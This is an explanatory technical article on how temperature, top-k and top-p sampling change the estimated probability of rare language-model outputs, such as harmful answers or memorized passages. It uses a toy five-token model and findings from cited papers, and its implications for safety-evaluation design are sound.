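# How temperature, top-k and top-p change the estimated probability of rare language model outputs

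## What is a rare output, and what does a sampler do to its probability?

Given some text, a language model computes a probability for every possible next word or word piece. A separate rule, the sampler, uses those probabilities to pick one. Developers control the sampler mainly through the settings temperature, top-k and top-p, which make the output more predictable or more varied without changing the model.

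Temperature, top-k and top-p also change how often the model produces outputs it almost never produces, such as a harmful answer to a request it normally refuses, a long passage copied from its training data, or a command that deletes the wrong files. Researchers want to know these frequencies before release, because even improbable outputs occur regularly when a model is heavily used. As Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) show in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, a harmful output with a probability of one in a million turns up about once a day if the model receives a million queries a day.

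How often a rare output appears depends on both the model and the sampler. Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that the harm rate in any safety test depends on the prompts, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling protocol, so changing any of these changes the rate even if the model stays the same. A laboratory that tests with one sampler and deploys with another therefore needs a way to convert its estimate to the deployment sampler.

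### From logits to text

The unit a model predicts is the token, a word or word piece. GPT-2, a small and much-studied model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. At each step the model gives every token in the vocabulary a raw score, its logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum of them all:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

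Here z_i is the logit of token i and p_i is its probability. Suppose a toy model has five tokens, with logits 4.09, 3.22, 2.30, 1.39 and 0. Their exponentials are about 60, 25, 10, 4 and 1, which sum to 100, so the probabilities are 0.60, 0.25, 0.10, 0.04 and 0.01. Adding the same constant to all five logits would not change the probabilities, which depend only on the differences between logits. Because an exponential is never zero, the softmax gives every token a nonzero probability, however low its logit.

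The sampler then picks a token, the token joins the text, and the model computes a fresh set of probabilities for the longer text. This repeats until the output ends. The probability of one exact string of tokens, its sequence probability, is therefore a product, with one factor for each token:

p(y_1, …, y_L | x) = p(y_1 | x) × p(y_2 | x, y_1) × … × p(y_L | x, y_1, …, y_(L−1))

where x is the prompt and y_1 to y_L are the L tokens of the output. In a real model the factors depend heavily on what came before. The toy model keeps its five probabilities the same at every step, whatever the preceding text, so that a reader can check each result by hand.

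### Temperature, top-k and top-p

The simplest sampler uses temperature one and no truncation, so it draws each token with exactly the probability the model gives it. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) call this the "base" policy in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, and we call it the "base sampler".

Temperature, written T, divides every logit before the softmax:

q_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

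In terms of probabilities, the same rule raises each p_i to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. This sharpens the distribution when the temperature is below one and flattens it when the temperature is above one. A temperature of 0.5 squares the toy probabilities before rescaling, which raises the first-ranked token from 0.60 to 0.83 and lowers the fifth-ranked token from 0.01 to about 0.0002. A temperature of 2 takes square roots instead, which lowers the first-ranked token to 0.41 and raises the fifth-ranked token to 0.053.

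As T approaches zero, the top token takes nearly all the probability (Grover, 2025, *Reliability Under Randomness*). The limit is greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. Cooper and colleagues point out that, for a given prompt, one continuation then has probability one and every other continuation has probability zero.

Top-k and top-p work by truncation. At each step they keep some of the tokens, discard the others and rescale what is left. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, write all methods of this type in one form:

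q_i = p_i / Z if token i is in the kept set, and q_i = 0 otherwise

The retained mass, Z, is the total probability of the kept set before rescaling. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens. With k = 2, the toy model keeps the tokens at 0.60 and 0.25, so Z is 0.85 and rescaling raises the two probabilities to about 0.71 and 0.29. Top-p keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities sum to at least p. With p = 0.9, the top two tokens sum to only 0.85, so the set also includes the third, which brings Z to 0.95. Z is somewhat above p here because top-p keeps the whole probability of the token that takes the sum past the threshold.

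Truncation exists because sampling from a model's full distribution produces poor prose. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, which introduced top-p, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) found that GPT-2's text became incoherent when they sampled this way. They blamed an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of tokens, each improbable alone but together probable enough to make a text incoherent. A fixed k doesn't suit every context, since hundreds of words are reasonable in some and only one in others. Under top-p, the number of tokens kept varies with the context, and they report that it is usually between one and a thousand.

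The tail of the token distribution matters a lot for rare outputs. Top-k and top-p set the probability of every token outside the kept set to exactly zero, which no temperature above zero can do.

### Three ways to be rare

Three outputs of the toy model show how a small probability can come about. The table gives their probabilities under the base sampler.

| Output | Tokens | Calculation | Probability | Why it is rare |
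|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | fifth-ranked token once, then first-ranked token twice | 0.01 × 0.60 × 0.60 | 0.0036, or 1 in 278 | one very unlikely token |
| U | third-ranked token three times | 0.10 × 0.10 × 0.10 | 0.001, or 1 in 1,000 | several fairly unlikely tokens |
| W | first-ranked token fifty times | 0.60 to the power 50 | about 8 × 10^−12, or 8 in a trillion | length |

Output W is rare even though it contains no unlikely token. It is the most probable of the about 9 × 10^34 fifty-token strings the toy model can produce.

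The same holds for real models, with larger numbers. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, count about 10^47 possible GPT-2 outputs of ten tokens. Any text longer than a phrase therefore normally has a tiny probability, which by itself doesn't mean the text is strange. Cooper and colleagues set a threshold above which a model's probability for a book passage is too high to explain without memorization, based on similar text that the model had never seen. For 50-token passages and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, the thresholds fell between 10^−27 and 10^−21. A passage with a probability of 10^−20 can therefore count as suspiciously likely, even though nobody will ever see the model produce it by chance.

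### Three quantities with one name

Papers on rare outputs use "the probability of a rare output" to mean at least three different things, and the sampler affects each one differently.

Sequence probability is the probability of one exact string, such as V or a particular paragraph of a novel. Someone who already has the text can compute it without sampling, by running the text through the model once and reading off the probability of each token.

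Event probability is the chance that an output for a fixed prompt has some property. It equals the sum of the sequence probabilities of all the strings with that property. Angell and colleagues define it for harm, as the chance that a judge, in their case a classifier, labels an output drawn for a given request harmful. The property can be anything that a program or a person can check. For example, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, ask how often a model trained on simple children's stories writes something very hard to read.

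Even in the toy model, an event can be much more probable than a single sequence that produces it. The probability that the fifth-ranked token appears at least once in three tokens is 1 − 0.99³, or 0.0297, about eight times that of V. V is only one of the 61 strings, out of 125 possible, that contain this token. With a real vocabulary and an answer several hundred tokens long, there are too many of these strings to list, and the most obvious harmful answer may account for only a small fraction of the total probability.

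In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) had to choose between two ways to measure how readily models give instructions for making dangerous chemicals. They could compute the probability of one fixed harmful sentence in a single pass through the model, but it might not track the chance of useful instructions in any wording. Repeated sampling measured that chance more directly but took far more compute. They used the probability of a fixed sentence for most of their experiments.

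In a third group of papers, the randomness comes from the prompt. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, draw prompts from a formal distribution, such as random strings of hexadecimal characters, and estimate how often the model's top-ranked next token is a particular target. They decode greedily, so each prompt either always produces the target or never does, and a probability of 10^−7 means that one prompt in ten million produces it. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, use the same definition. These probabilities have no temperature to convert from in the usual sense, because greedy decoding adds no randomness. With a sampler that does, one would have to estimate how likely each prompt is to produce the target, instead of how many prompts produce it.

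Deployment mixes both kinds of chance, since users send varied prompts and the sampler draws an answer to each. Jones and colleagues combine them in what they call aggregate risk, the probability that at least one of n prompts produces the behaviour when the model answers each prompt once:

1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2) … (1 − p_n)

where p_i is the event probability for prompt i. A thousand prompts with an event probability of 0.001 each give an aggregate risk of 63 percent.

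It is not always clear which quantity a published figure measures. Kaur gives the example of the model card, a public summary of test results, for Anthropic's Claude 2. It lists 4 prompts out of 328 for which the model gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal. The testers sampled five responses per prompt at temperature one, 1,640 in all, but the card counts prompts rather than responses. For one of the four prompts, about half of the sampled responses were bad. The card does not disclose enough to calculate the rate per response, which is the rate a user would encounter.

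### Why counting fails

The obvious way to estimate an event probability is to draw many outputs and count the hits. It is unbiased and needs no knowledge of the model's internals, and for common events it works well. For an event of probability μ and N independent draws, Yang and colleagues give the relative standard error, the typical error as a fraction of the true value:

√((1 − μ) / (Nμ))

When μ is small, this is close to one divided by the square root of the expected number of hits, so the number of misses barely affects it.

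If an event has a probability of 1 in 100,000, then 100,000 draws will produce it once on average, with a 37 percent chance of not producing it at all. It takes about 300,000 draws to have a 95 percent chance of seeing the event at least once. With 400,000 draws, the typical error in the estimated probability is still half the true value, which is usable if only the order of magnitude matters. Reducing the error to 10 percent takes ten million draws. The number of draws needed for a given relative error is roughly inversely proportional to the event's probability, so a 10 percent error at a probability of 10^−9 takes about 10^11 draws.

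*Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, a 2024 paper, estimates how many attempts a user needs before a target text is likely to appear. We can put the toy outputs on the same scale.

 By that 2024 paper's measure, a text with probability p appears at least once in n attempts with a chance of 1 − (1 − p)^n. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) turns this round to give the number of attempts for a desired chance P:

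n ≥ log(1 − P) / log(1 − p)

For a 95 percent chance of appearing once, V needs 831 attempts and U needs 2,995. W needs about 370 billion.

Tests often end with no hits, which limits how high the true rate is likely to be but doesn't show that it is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of n misses in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the "rule of three", which says that after n draws without a hit, the rate is below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence. Kaur applies the exact version to a benchmark of 520 harmful prompts. If none of them produces a harmful output, the upper bound on the harm rate is 0.57 percent, or one in 174, which is far higher than one in a million. A model with a true rate of 1 in 100,000 would get through 10,000 independent trials without a failure 90.5 percent of the time.

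The bound assumes independent draws. Repeated samples from one prompt meet that condition, but prompts that share a template often do not. Kaur calculates that families of ten related prompts with a correlation of 0.1 cut the effective number of trials nearly in half. The bound also applies only to the sampler that produced the draws, so zero hits in n draws at one temperature do not limit the rate at another temperature to 3/n.

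Wu and Hilton observe that when an output's probability is far below 1/n, its count in n samples is almost always zero, whether the probability is 10^−10 or 10^−20. Such small probabilities therefore can't be distinguished by counting. To get reference values for events with probabilities between 10^−9 and 10^−5, they ran about 4.3 billion random prompts for each combination of model and prompt distribution, which was feasible because their models had at most four layers.

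The probability of some rare events can be estimated without waiting for them to occur, because the model supplies probabilities as well as tokens. Yang and colleagues estimated the probability that a given token appears anywhere in a 50-token GPT-2 output. They drew ordinary outputs and, in each one, added up the probability the model gave the token at every step until it first appeared. On average, these sums equal the probability of the event. For one token they obtained 3.97 × 10^−9 with a relative standard error of 0.74 percent, from about a million outputs. Counting the outputs that contained the token would have found 0.004 on average. The method requires knowing in advance which token completes the event. A harmful answer has no such token, because it can be worded in any number of ways.

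## What happens when truncation removes a token that a rare output needs?

At each step, top-k and top-p give every token outside the kept set a probability of zero and divide the others by the retained mass, Z. Since a sequence probability is a product of token probabilities, a single token outside the kept set makes the probability of the whole sequence zero. If every token is inside, the sequence survives, and its new probability is

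q(y | x) = p(y | x) / (Z_1 × Z_2 × … × Z_L)

where p(y | x) is its probability under the base sampler and Z_t is the retained mass at step t. No retained mass is larger than one, so a surviving sequence never becomes less probable.

With top-p at 0.9, the toy model keeps its first three tokens at every step, and Z is always 0.95. The probabilities of the three rare outputs then change as follows.

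| Output | Base sampler | Top-p 0.9 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| V (fifth-ranked token once, first-ranked token twice) | 0.0036 | 0 | impossible |
| U (third-ranked token three times) | 0.001 | 0.001 / 0.95³ = 0.00117 | up 17 percent |
| W (first-ranked token fifty times) | 8.1 × 10^−12 | 8.1 × 10^−12 / 0.95^50 = 1.05 × 10^−10 | up 13-fold |

Under the base sampler, V is 3.6 times as probable as U. Truncation reverses their order by making V impossible, while U can still occur. Before truncation, V needed 831 attempts for a 95 percent chance of appearing. For the same chance, W now needs about 29 billion attempts instead of 370 billion.

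### The kept-set test

To find out whether a sequence survives, one checks each of its tokens against the cutoff at that token's step. Under top-k, the token has to rank among the k most probable. For top-p, *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (2026) gives a convenient form of the rule: a token stays if the tokens more probable than it sum to less than p. In the toy model, the tokens above the third-ranked one sum to 0.85, so it passes at 0.9. Those above the fourth-ranked one sum to 0.95, so it fails. (If the sampler applies a temperature before the cut, the test has to use the probabilities after temperature.)

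Researchers who measure memorization routinely face this problem. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) describes computing the probability that a model reproduces a book passage under top-k sampling with k = 40. If any token in the passage ranks 41st or lower, the passage has a probability of zero, however probable its other tokens are.

A token with a high enough probability survives truncation whatever the probabilities of the other tokens. Top-p always keeps a token with a probability above 1 − p, because the other tokens together hold less than p. Top-k always keeps a token with a probability above 1/(k + 1), which is 2.4 percent for k = 40, because at most k tokens can be that probable. An output that is rare only because it is long, like W, therefore survives easily, while one that is rare because of a single very unlikely token,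 like V, is the most likely to lose a token it needs.

Below those levels, whether truncation keeps a token depends on how the model spreads the rest of its probability. Top-p removes the most tokens when the model is most confident. Hewitt and colleagues found that GPT-2 gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96 after a document's opening word "Donald". Top-p at 0.95 then keeps only "Trump", and it would discard even a runner-up with a probability of almost 4 percent. After the word "The", top-p keeps more than ten thousand tokens, so some of them have a probability below 1 in 10,000.

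Suppose a model starts its answer to a harmful request with the same refusing word 96 percent of the time. Top-p at 0.95 removes every other opening, so the model can give a harmful answer only if it starts with that word and then changes course. Top-k with k = 40 would keep 39 other openings, but it would discard thousands of reasonable tokens after "The".

Many systems use both top-k and top-p, and the order matters. By default llama.cpp, a widely used program for running open models, applies top-k first, rescales the remaining probabilities, and then applies top-p. This combination can remove a token that either method would keep on its own. In the toy model, top-k with k = 3 keeps the third-ranked token, and so does top-p at 0.89, because the probabilities of the two tokens above it sum to 0.85. After top-k and rescaling, those two probabilities sum to 0.85 / 0.95, or about 0.895, so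 top-p removes the third token.

### How much a surviving output can gain

Top-p never retains less than p at any step. A surviving sequence of n tokens can therefore gain at most a factor of p^−n:

| Top-p setting | 10 tokens | 50 tokens | 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 152 |
| 0.95 | 1.7 | 13 | 1.4 × 10^11 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 194 | 7.6 × 10^22 |

Output W's probability rises only 13-fold at top-p 0.9, well below the ceiling of 194, because the toy model's retained mass is 0.95 rather than 0.9. Setting top-p to 0.95 would keep the same three tokens, and W's gain would equal the ceiling for that setting. The ceiling has little practical use for long texts, since the gain can't raise any probability above one.

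The gain comes from the outputs that truncation removes. When the toy model generates fifty tokens under the base sampler, only 7.7 percent of its outputs (0.95^50) contain neither the fourth- nor the fifth-ranked token at any step. Truncation redistributes the other 92.3 percent of the probability among these outputs, which makes them 13 times as likely (1 / 0.077).

Top-k guarantees a much smaller retained mass than top-p. The k most probable tokens hold at least k divided by the vocabulary size, which is 0.0008 for GPT-2 with k = 40. Truncation could then multiply a token's probability by 1,256, but only if the model assigned equal probability to all 50,257 tokens. Retained masses are much higher in practice. Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *The Truncation Blind Spot*, ran human-written texts through five open models and found an average retained mass of 0.92 for both top-k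 with k = 50 and top-p at 0.9. With that average, a fifty-token text that survives truncation would become at least 65 times as probable under either method, and at most 194 times as probable under top-p.

### Unequal gains

In the toy model, truncation raises the probability of all surviving sequences of the same length by the same factor, because Z never changes. In a real model, the retained mass depends on the text so far. Suppose two fifty-token texts are equally probable under the base sampler and both survive truncation. The first passes through predictable contexts where the sampler retains 99 percent of the probability at each step, so its probability rises by a factor of 1.65. If the sampler retains only 92 percent at each step of the second, because its contexts are more open, that text's probability rises by a factor of 65. The second text is then 39 times as probable as the first.

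Kempton and Burrell (2025), in *Local Normalization Distortion and the Thermodynamic Formalism of Decoding Strategies*, call this effect "local normalization distortion". It is "local" because the sampler rescales the probabilities at each step separately. The distortion for a surviving sequence of L tokens is the factor by which its probability rises, 1 / (Z_1 × … × Z_L), where Z_i is the probability mass retained at step i. Under top-p this factor lies between 1 and p^−L, so truncation can change the ratio between the probabilities of two surviving sequences of that length by at most a factor of p^−L. For fifty-token texts the limit is 13 at top-p 0.95 and 194 at 0.9.

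Top-k sets no useful limit on how much probability truncation removes at each step, even when it removes no more than top-p on average. Garcés Arias and colleagues found that k = 50 retained the same average probability as top-p at 0.9. But when many next tokens are plausible, top-k can retain far less than its average, while top-p would keep more tokens. Anyone comparing two rare texts under top-k therefore has to compute how much truncation distorts the probability of each.

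Truncation can avoid this distortion. In *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation*, Gareev, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) removed the same sequences as top-k or top-p but rescaled all the surviving sequences by the same factor. This method, which they call global normalization, preserves the model's ratio between the probabilities of any two surviving sequences. Ordinary truncation can reverse their order. In the paper's example, with an alphabet of four symbols and k = 2, both "ab" and "ba" survive, but the model gives "ab" the higher probability and the sampler gives it the lower one. They also proved that, for top-p and texts of up to n tokens, the average log-ratio between the locally and globally normalized distributions is at most n log(1/p), the logarithm of the ceiling p^−n.

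Gareev and colleagues found that global normalization produced worse text than local normalization on Pythia, a family of small open models. They used MAUVE, which automatically scores how closely a set of generated texts resembles human writing. For the 2.8-billion-parameter model at top-p 0.9, local normalization scored 0.51 and global normalization 0.11. They suggest that the distortion from local normalization helps because repetitive text is highly predictable, so its retained masses are close to one and its probability increases less than that of other text. The experiment covered only small models, and the team had to approximate the global distribution, but the result gives developers no reason to switch to global normalization.

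It is therefore unreliable to estimate a rare output's probability by drawing many outputs from the base sampler, discarding those that fail the kept-set test and counting how often the rare output appears among the rest. This frequency is correct for the globally normalized distribution, but deployed systems use local normalization. The two agree in the toy model, where Z is constant and the outputs being compared have the same length. In a real model they can differ, because the retained masses vary from one text to another.

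### From one wording to a whole behaviour

A behaviour usually has many wordings, and truncation removes some and strengthens others. The event probability after truncation is the sum over the surviving wordings, each with its own gain:

q(E | x) = Σ p(y | x) / (Z_1 × … × Z_L), summed over every surviving y in E

An event keeps some probability as long as at least one of its wordings remains possible after truncation. Suppose V and U are the only two wordings of a harmful answer. Under the base sampler, the answer has a probability of 0.0046. Top-p 0.9 makes the more probable wording impossible, and the answer's probability falls to 0.00117, about a quarter of its former value. If every wording needs a removed token, the event's probability falls to zero. For example, the probability that the fifth-ranked token appears at least once in three tokens drops from 0.0297 to zero.

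Truncation makes an event more probable if a larger share of the event's probability survives than of the probability of all outputs, and less probable if a smaller share survives. In the toy model, 85.7 percent of the probability of all three-token outputs survives, so an event becomes more probable if more than 85.7 percent of its own probability survives. Truncation can therefore make a harmful behaviour more common if the behaviour consists mostly of probable tokens. For example, a model may have learned a fixed harmful answer well but seldom start it. Truncation makes that answer more common if the tokens that start it survive.

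The probability of a single exact wording can be misleading. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) studied how likely models are to reproduce training texts under top-k with k = 40, either exactly or with a few tokens changed. Some passages had a probability of 0 in their exact wording but more than 0.85 when near-copies were included. A single token outside the top 40 makes the exact wording's probability 0, even if the model reproduces the rest of the passage almost every time.

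Near-copies also matter when truncation keeps the exact text. Given the start of a passage from *The Great Gatsby*, Llama 1 13B continued it exactly with a probability of 0.143. Two slightly different continuations had probabilities of 0.148 and 0.067, so the probability of an exact or near-exact copy was at least 0.358. Listing all such variants is infeasible, because more than 10^12 strings differ from a given fifty-token text in at most two tokens. A probability of zero for one wording therefore shows that the sampler can't produce that wording, but doesn't determine the probability of the behaviour.

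### Why developers cut the tail

Developers truncate to improve the text, and any effect on rare harmful outputs is incidental. Hewitt and colleagues explain the benefit by treating a model's distribution as a mixture of two parts:

p = λ × (true distribution) + (1 − λ) × (nearly uniform distribution)

Hewitt and colleagues treat a language model's distribution as a mixture of the true distribution, which covers the words that could really come next, and a nearly uniform smoothing distribution, which spreads a little probability over the entire vocabulary. Training encourages smoothing because the penalty for a word that appears grows without limit as the model's probability for it approaches zero. Smoothing is useful for scoring text but harmful for generating it. When Hewitt and colleagues smoothed a simple model that predicts each word from the previous four, its text turned into nonsense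 as soon as the sampler drew a word that only the smoothing had made possible, because the model had never seen the resulting context. They therefore see truncation as an attempt to remove the smoothing and recover the true distribution.

Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) proved in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* that a cutoff can remove every impossible token (one whose true probability is zero) if the model never gives a token less than a fraction f of its true probability. The true probabilities of all possible tokens sum to one, so the model gives these tokens a total probability of at least f. That leaves at most 1 − f for any impossible token. A sampler that keeps only tokens with a model probability above 1 − f will therefore never draw an impossible one.

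The condition is hard to meet. With f = 0.99, the threshold is 0.01, which would remove many sensible words in open contexts. Hewitt and colleagues tested fixed thresholds between 0.0001 and 0.001. For a threshold of 0.0003, the guarantee holds only if the model underestimates no token by more than 0.03 percent of its true probability. Finlayson and colleagues call thresholds a coarse tool that necessarily discards some valid tokens. The guarantee also covers only whether a token could occur in real text. A harmful answer is made of ordinary words, so it can pass any such threshold.

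The case for truncation may be weaker for some models than it was for GPT-2. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026) reports tests of thirteen models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects. When the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, six models lost 17 to 38 points of accuracy and the other seven lost at most 10. On the models that held their accuracy, no truncation method beat plain sampling at a temperature of 0.7 or 1.0. The exam doesn't measure the quality of long prose, but the finding suggests that some developers could switch truncation off with little loss in performance, which would make the outputs it had ruled out possible again.

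### What truncation removes from human writing

The smoothing view suggests that the tail is mostly noise. Garcés Arias and colleagues tested how much of the tail people use. At each step of 5,261 human-written texts from fiction, Wikipedia and news, they checked whether the writer's token was in the model's kept set. The table gives the share of human tokens outside the kept set, averaged over the five models.

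| Sampler | Human tokens outside the kept set |
|---|---|
| top-k, k = 1 (greedy decoding) | 49.5% |
| top-k, k = 10 | 18.1% |
| top-k, k = 50 | 8.1% |
| top-p 0.9 | 8.0% |
| top-p 0.95 | 3.9% |
| top-p 0.99 | 0.8% |

The token that the human writer used usually ranked first or second in the model's predictions, but the average rank was between 50 and 155, depending on the type of text, because a small share of tokens ranked extremely low. In a separate analysis of three GPT-2 models, top-k sampling with k = 10 excluded 42 percent of the tokens in content words, such as the nouns and verbs that carry a text's subject matter, compared with 12 percent of those in function words, such as "the" and "of".

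Across the methods that Garcés Arias and colleagues tested, the share of human tokens excluded was close to the share of probability removed. In one comparison, top-p at 0.9 removed about 8 percent of the probability and 8.8 percent of the human tokens. On average, people use the tail about as often as the models predict, which is evidence against the idea that the tail is mostly noise. However, the researchers caution that this average match does not prove the models' probabilities right in any particular context.

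Garcés Arias and colleagues warn against using these rates to work out how many whole passages survive, because exclusions can depend on one another. If 8 percent of tokens fell outside the kept set independently, only 1.5 percent of fifty-token human passages would pass the kept-set test. If exclusions cluster in difficult passages, more of the other passages survive intact. Memorized passages pass far more often than ordinary human writing because the model gives their tokens unusually high probabilities.

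Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their analysis. They consider it very difficult to derive how truncation affects whole sequences, including which kinds of text it makes impossible, and they warn that it may stop models from generating text about names and topics that are already rare. The kept-set test shows whether truncation makes any one text impossible, but nobody has a general description of the texts that fail the test.

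### Texts that cannot end

Truncation can also remove the end-of-text token, which ends a model's output. If it does so at every step, the output never ends. For example, if the toy model's fifth-ranked token ended the text, outputs would average 100 tokens under the base sampler but would never end at top-p 0.9.

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2020) proved in *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding* that truncation can make a model generate endless text even if the model itself gives endless text a probability of zero. In their example, the end-of-text token always has the lowest probability in the vocabulary, so truncation that removes even one token at each step always removes it, and the text never ends. The ceiling p^−n does not prevent this, because it grows without limit as n increases.

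Welleck and colleagues also looked for endless outputs in trained models, counting an output as endless if it reached 1,500 tokens, more than ten times the longest training text. The base sampler never produced one. With top-p at 0.2, an unusually tight setting, 0.06 percent of outputs from one type of recurrent network and 0.13 percent from another were endless. Greedy decoding raised these figures to about 12 percent and 1.5 percent. For a small GPT-2 model under greedy decoding, 38 percent of outputs reached a shorter limit of 500 tokens. Endless outputs became rarer as the samplers kept more tokens, so they should be uncommon at top-p 0.9 or 0.95. Their remedy is to always keep the end-of-text token, whatever its rank.

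Truncation can also keep a model in a repetition loop. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* shows that when the token that continues a loop has a probability of at least p, top-p removes every alternative. If that probability is 0.95 at every step, the base sampler leaves the loop after 19 more tokens on average, but top-p at 0.9 never leaves it. Hewitt and colleagues gave GPT-2 large prompts that already contained a repeated phrase. The model kept repeating in 47 percent of its outputs under top-p and in 23 percent under a fixed probability threshold, which leaves more alternatives when the model is confident. Truncation can therefore make endless repetition common even when it is rare under the base sampler, so a test with the base sampler could miss it.

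## How does temperature change the probability of a whole sequence?

Temperature removes no tokens, but lowering it shrinks the tail of the next-token distribution, as Holtzman and colleagues note. Lowering it can still make some rare outputs more probable. In the toy model, cooling makes V and U rarer, but W becomes ten million times more probable when the temperature falls from 1 to 0.5.

### The tempered formula

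Temperature raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results. The sum it divides by is the step's normalizer:

S_t = Σ_v p(v | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1))^(1/T)

where v runs over all tokens. Multiplying the tempered token probabilities along the sequence gives

q_T(y | x) = p(y | x)^(1/T) / (S_1 × S_2 × … × S_L)

The numerator depends only on the sequence's base probability, while the denominator depends on the contexts in the sequence, because each has its own next-token distribution and so its own normalizer.

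The toy model's normalizer is the same at every step. At T = 0.5, it is 0.60² + 0.25² + 0.10² + 0.04² + 0.01² = 0.4342, so V's probability is 0.0036² / 0.4342³, or 0.00016. The table shows the results for all three outputs.

| Output | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| V (fifth-ranked token once, first-ranked token twice) | 0.00016 (down 23-fold) | 0.0036 | 0.0089 (up 2.5-fold) |
| U (third-ranked token three times) | 0.000012 (down 82-fold) | 0.001 | 0.0047 (up 4.7-fold) |
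| W (first-ranked token fifty times) | 0.000085 (up ten-million-fold) | 8.1 × 10^−12 | 4.2 × 10^−20 (down 190-million-fold) |

Under the base sampler, U is more than 100 million times as probable as W, but at T = 0.5, W is seven times as probable as U. A 95 percent chance of seeing W at least once takes about 35,000 attempts at T = 0.5, compared with 370 billion under the base sampler. For V, it takes about 19,000 attempts, up from 831.

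Cooling to T = 0.5 multiplies each token's probability p by p / 0.4342. Only the first-ranked token has a probability above 0.4342, so only its probability rises, by a factor of 1.38. The third-ranked token's probability falls by a factor of 4.3 and the fifth-ranked token's by a factor of 43. In V, the first token's probability falls heavily and the other two rise a little. In U, all three fall by a factor of 4.3, so U's probability falls further than V's even though none of its tokens is as unlikely as V's first.

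### Growth with length

At any temperature, the logarithm of the change is a sum with one term per token:

log [q_T(y | x) / p(y | x)] = Σ_t [(1/T − 1) log p_t − log S_t]

where p_t is the base probability of the sequence's t-th token. If the terms keep roughly the same average as the text gets longer, the factor itself grows or shrinks exponentially. A run of first-ranked tokens in the toy model gains a factor of 25 over ten tokens at T = 0.5, ten million over fifty and 10^14 over a hundred.

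Because W is the text that greedy decoding produces, its probability keeps growing as the temperature falls until it approaches one. It reaches 0.22 at T = 0.25 and 0.99 at T = 0.1. A test that draws 10,000 outputs at temperature one has about a one in 12 million chance of containing W, yet a system running at T = 0.25 would produce it more than one time in five. If W were harmful, the test would almost certainly miss the system's most common failure.

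### Surprisal against entropy

A simple test shows which way a small change of temperature moves a sequence. It uses two quantities, both in natural logarithms. The surprisal of a token is minus the log of its probability, so unlikely tokens have high surprisal. The surprisal of a sequence is the sum over its tokens, which equals minus the log of the sequence probability. The entropy of a next-token distribution is the average surprisal of a token drawn from it:

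H = −Σ_v p(v) log p(v)

In the toy model, the surprisals of the five tokens are 0.51, 1.39, 2.30, 3.22 and 4.61, and the entropy is 1.06 at every step.

To derive the test, write the tempered log probability as (1/T) log p(y | x) − Σ_t log S_t and increase 1/T slightly from one. The first part changes at the rate log p(y | x), which is minus the sequence's surprisal. Each log S_t changes at the rate Σ_v p(v) log p(v), which is minus the entropy at that step. The log probability of the sequence therefore changes at the rate

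(H_1 + H_2 + … + H_L) − surprisal of y

A slight decrease in temperature raises a sequence's probability exactly when its total surprisal is below the sum of the next-token entropies along its path, and a slight increase has the opposite effect. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) derives the same kind of comparison for single predictions, where it shows whether a classifier is overconfident.

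| Output | Surprisal | Sum of entropies | Change on cooling to T = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| V | 5.63 | 3.17 | down 2.5 percent |
| U | 6.91 | 3.17 | down 3.7 percent |
| W | 25.54 | 52.91 | up 32 percent |

W has the highest surprisal of the three, but it also passes through fifty steps at which the model could have chosen something less likely. The effect of temperature depends on whether a text is more or less predictable than the model's usual output in the same contexts. For texts drawn from the base sampler, surprisal and summed entropy are equal on average, so a typical output has a surprisal close to its summed entropy. The surprisal of a text made up entirely of top-ranked tokens can never exceed its summed entropy, since the lowest surprisal at each step cannot exceed the average at that step.

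A text's low probability isn't enough to determine whether cooling will make it more or less likely, because even an ordinary sentence can have a low probability. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, sampled sentences from a GPT-2 model at a temperature of 0.85, and the question "so what's going to happen?" had a probability of about 3 in 100 million. The test also requires the entropies, which depend on the model's full distribution at each step and not just the probability of the token that appears.

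### Larger changes of temperature

The test applies to small temperature changes, but it can also be used to predict the effect of some larger ones. Mattei and Loureiro prove that the log probability of any one outcome is a concave function of 1/T, meaning that its slope never increases as 1/T rises. A sequence's log probability is a sum of such functions, so it is concave too. As the temperature falls, a sequence's probability may rise at first, but once it starts to fall, it can't rise again. Slight cooling already makes V and U less likely, so any further cooling makes them even less likely.

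Lowering the temperature can make a sequence more likely at first and then less likely. Replacing one of W's fifty tokens with the second-ranked token gives a text with a probability of 3.4 × 10^−12 under the base sampler. As the temperature drops, that probability rises to a peak of about 0.7 percent near T = 0.22, then falls toward zero, because greedy decoding would never choose the second-ranked token. A system at a moderately low temperature can therefore produce an output that practically never appears at temperature one or under greedy decoding.

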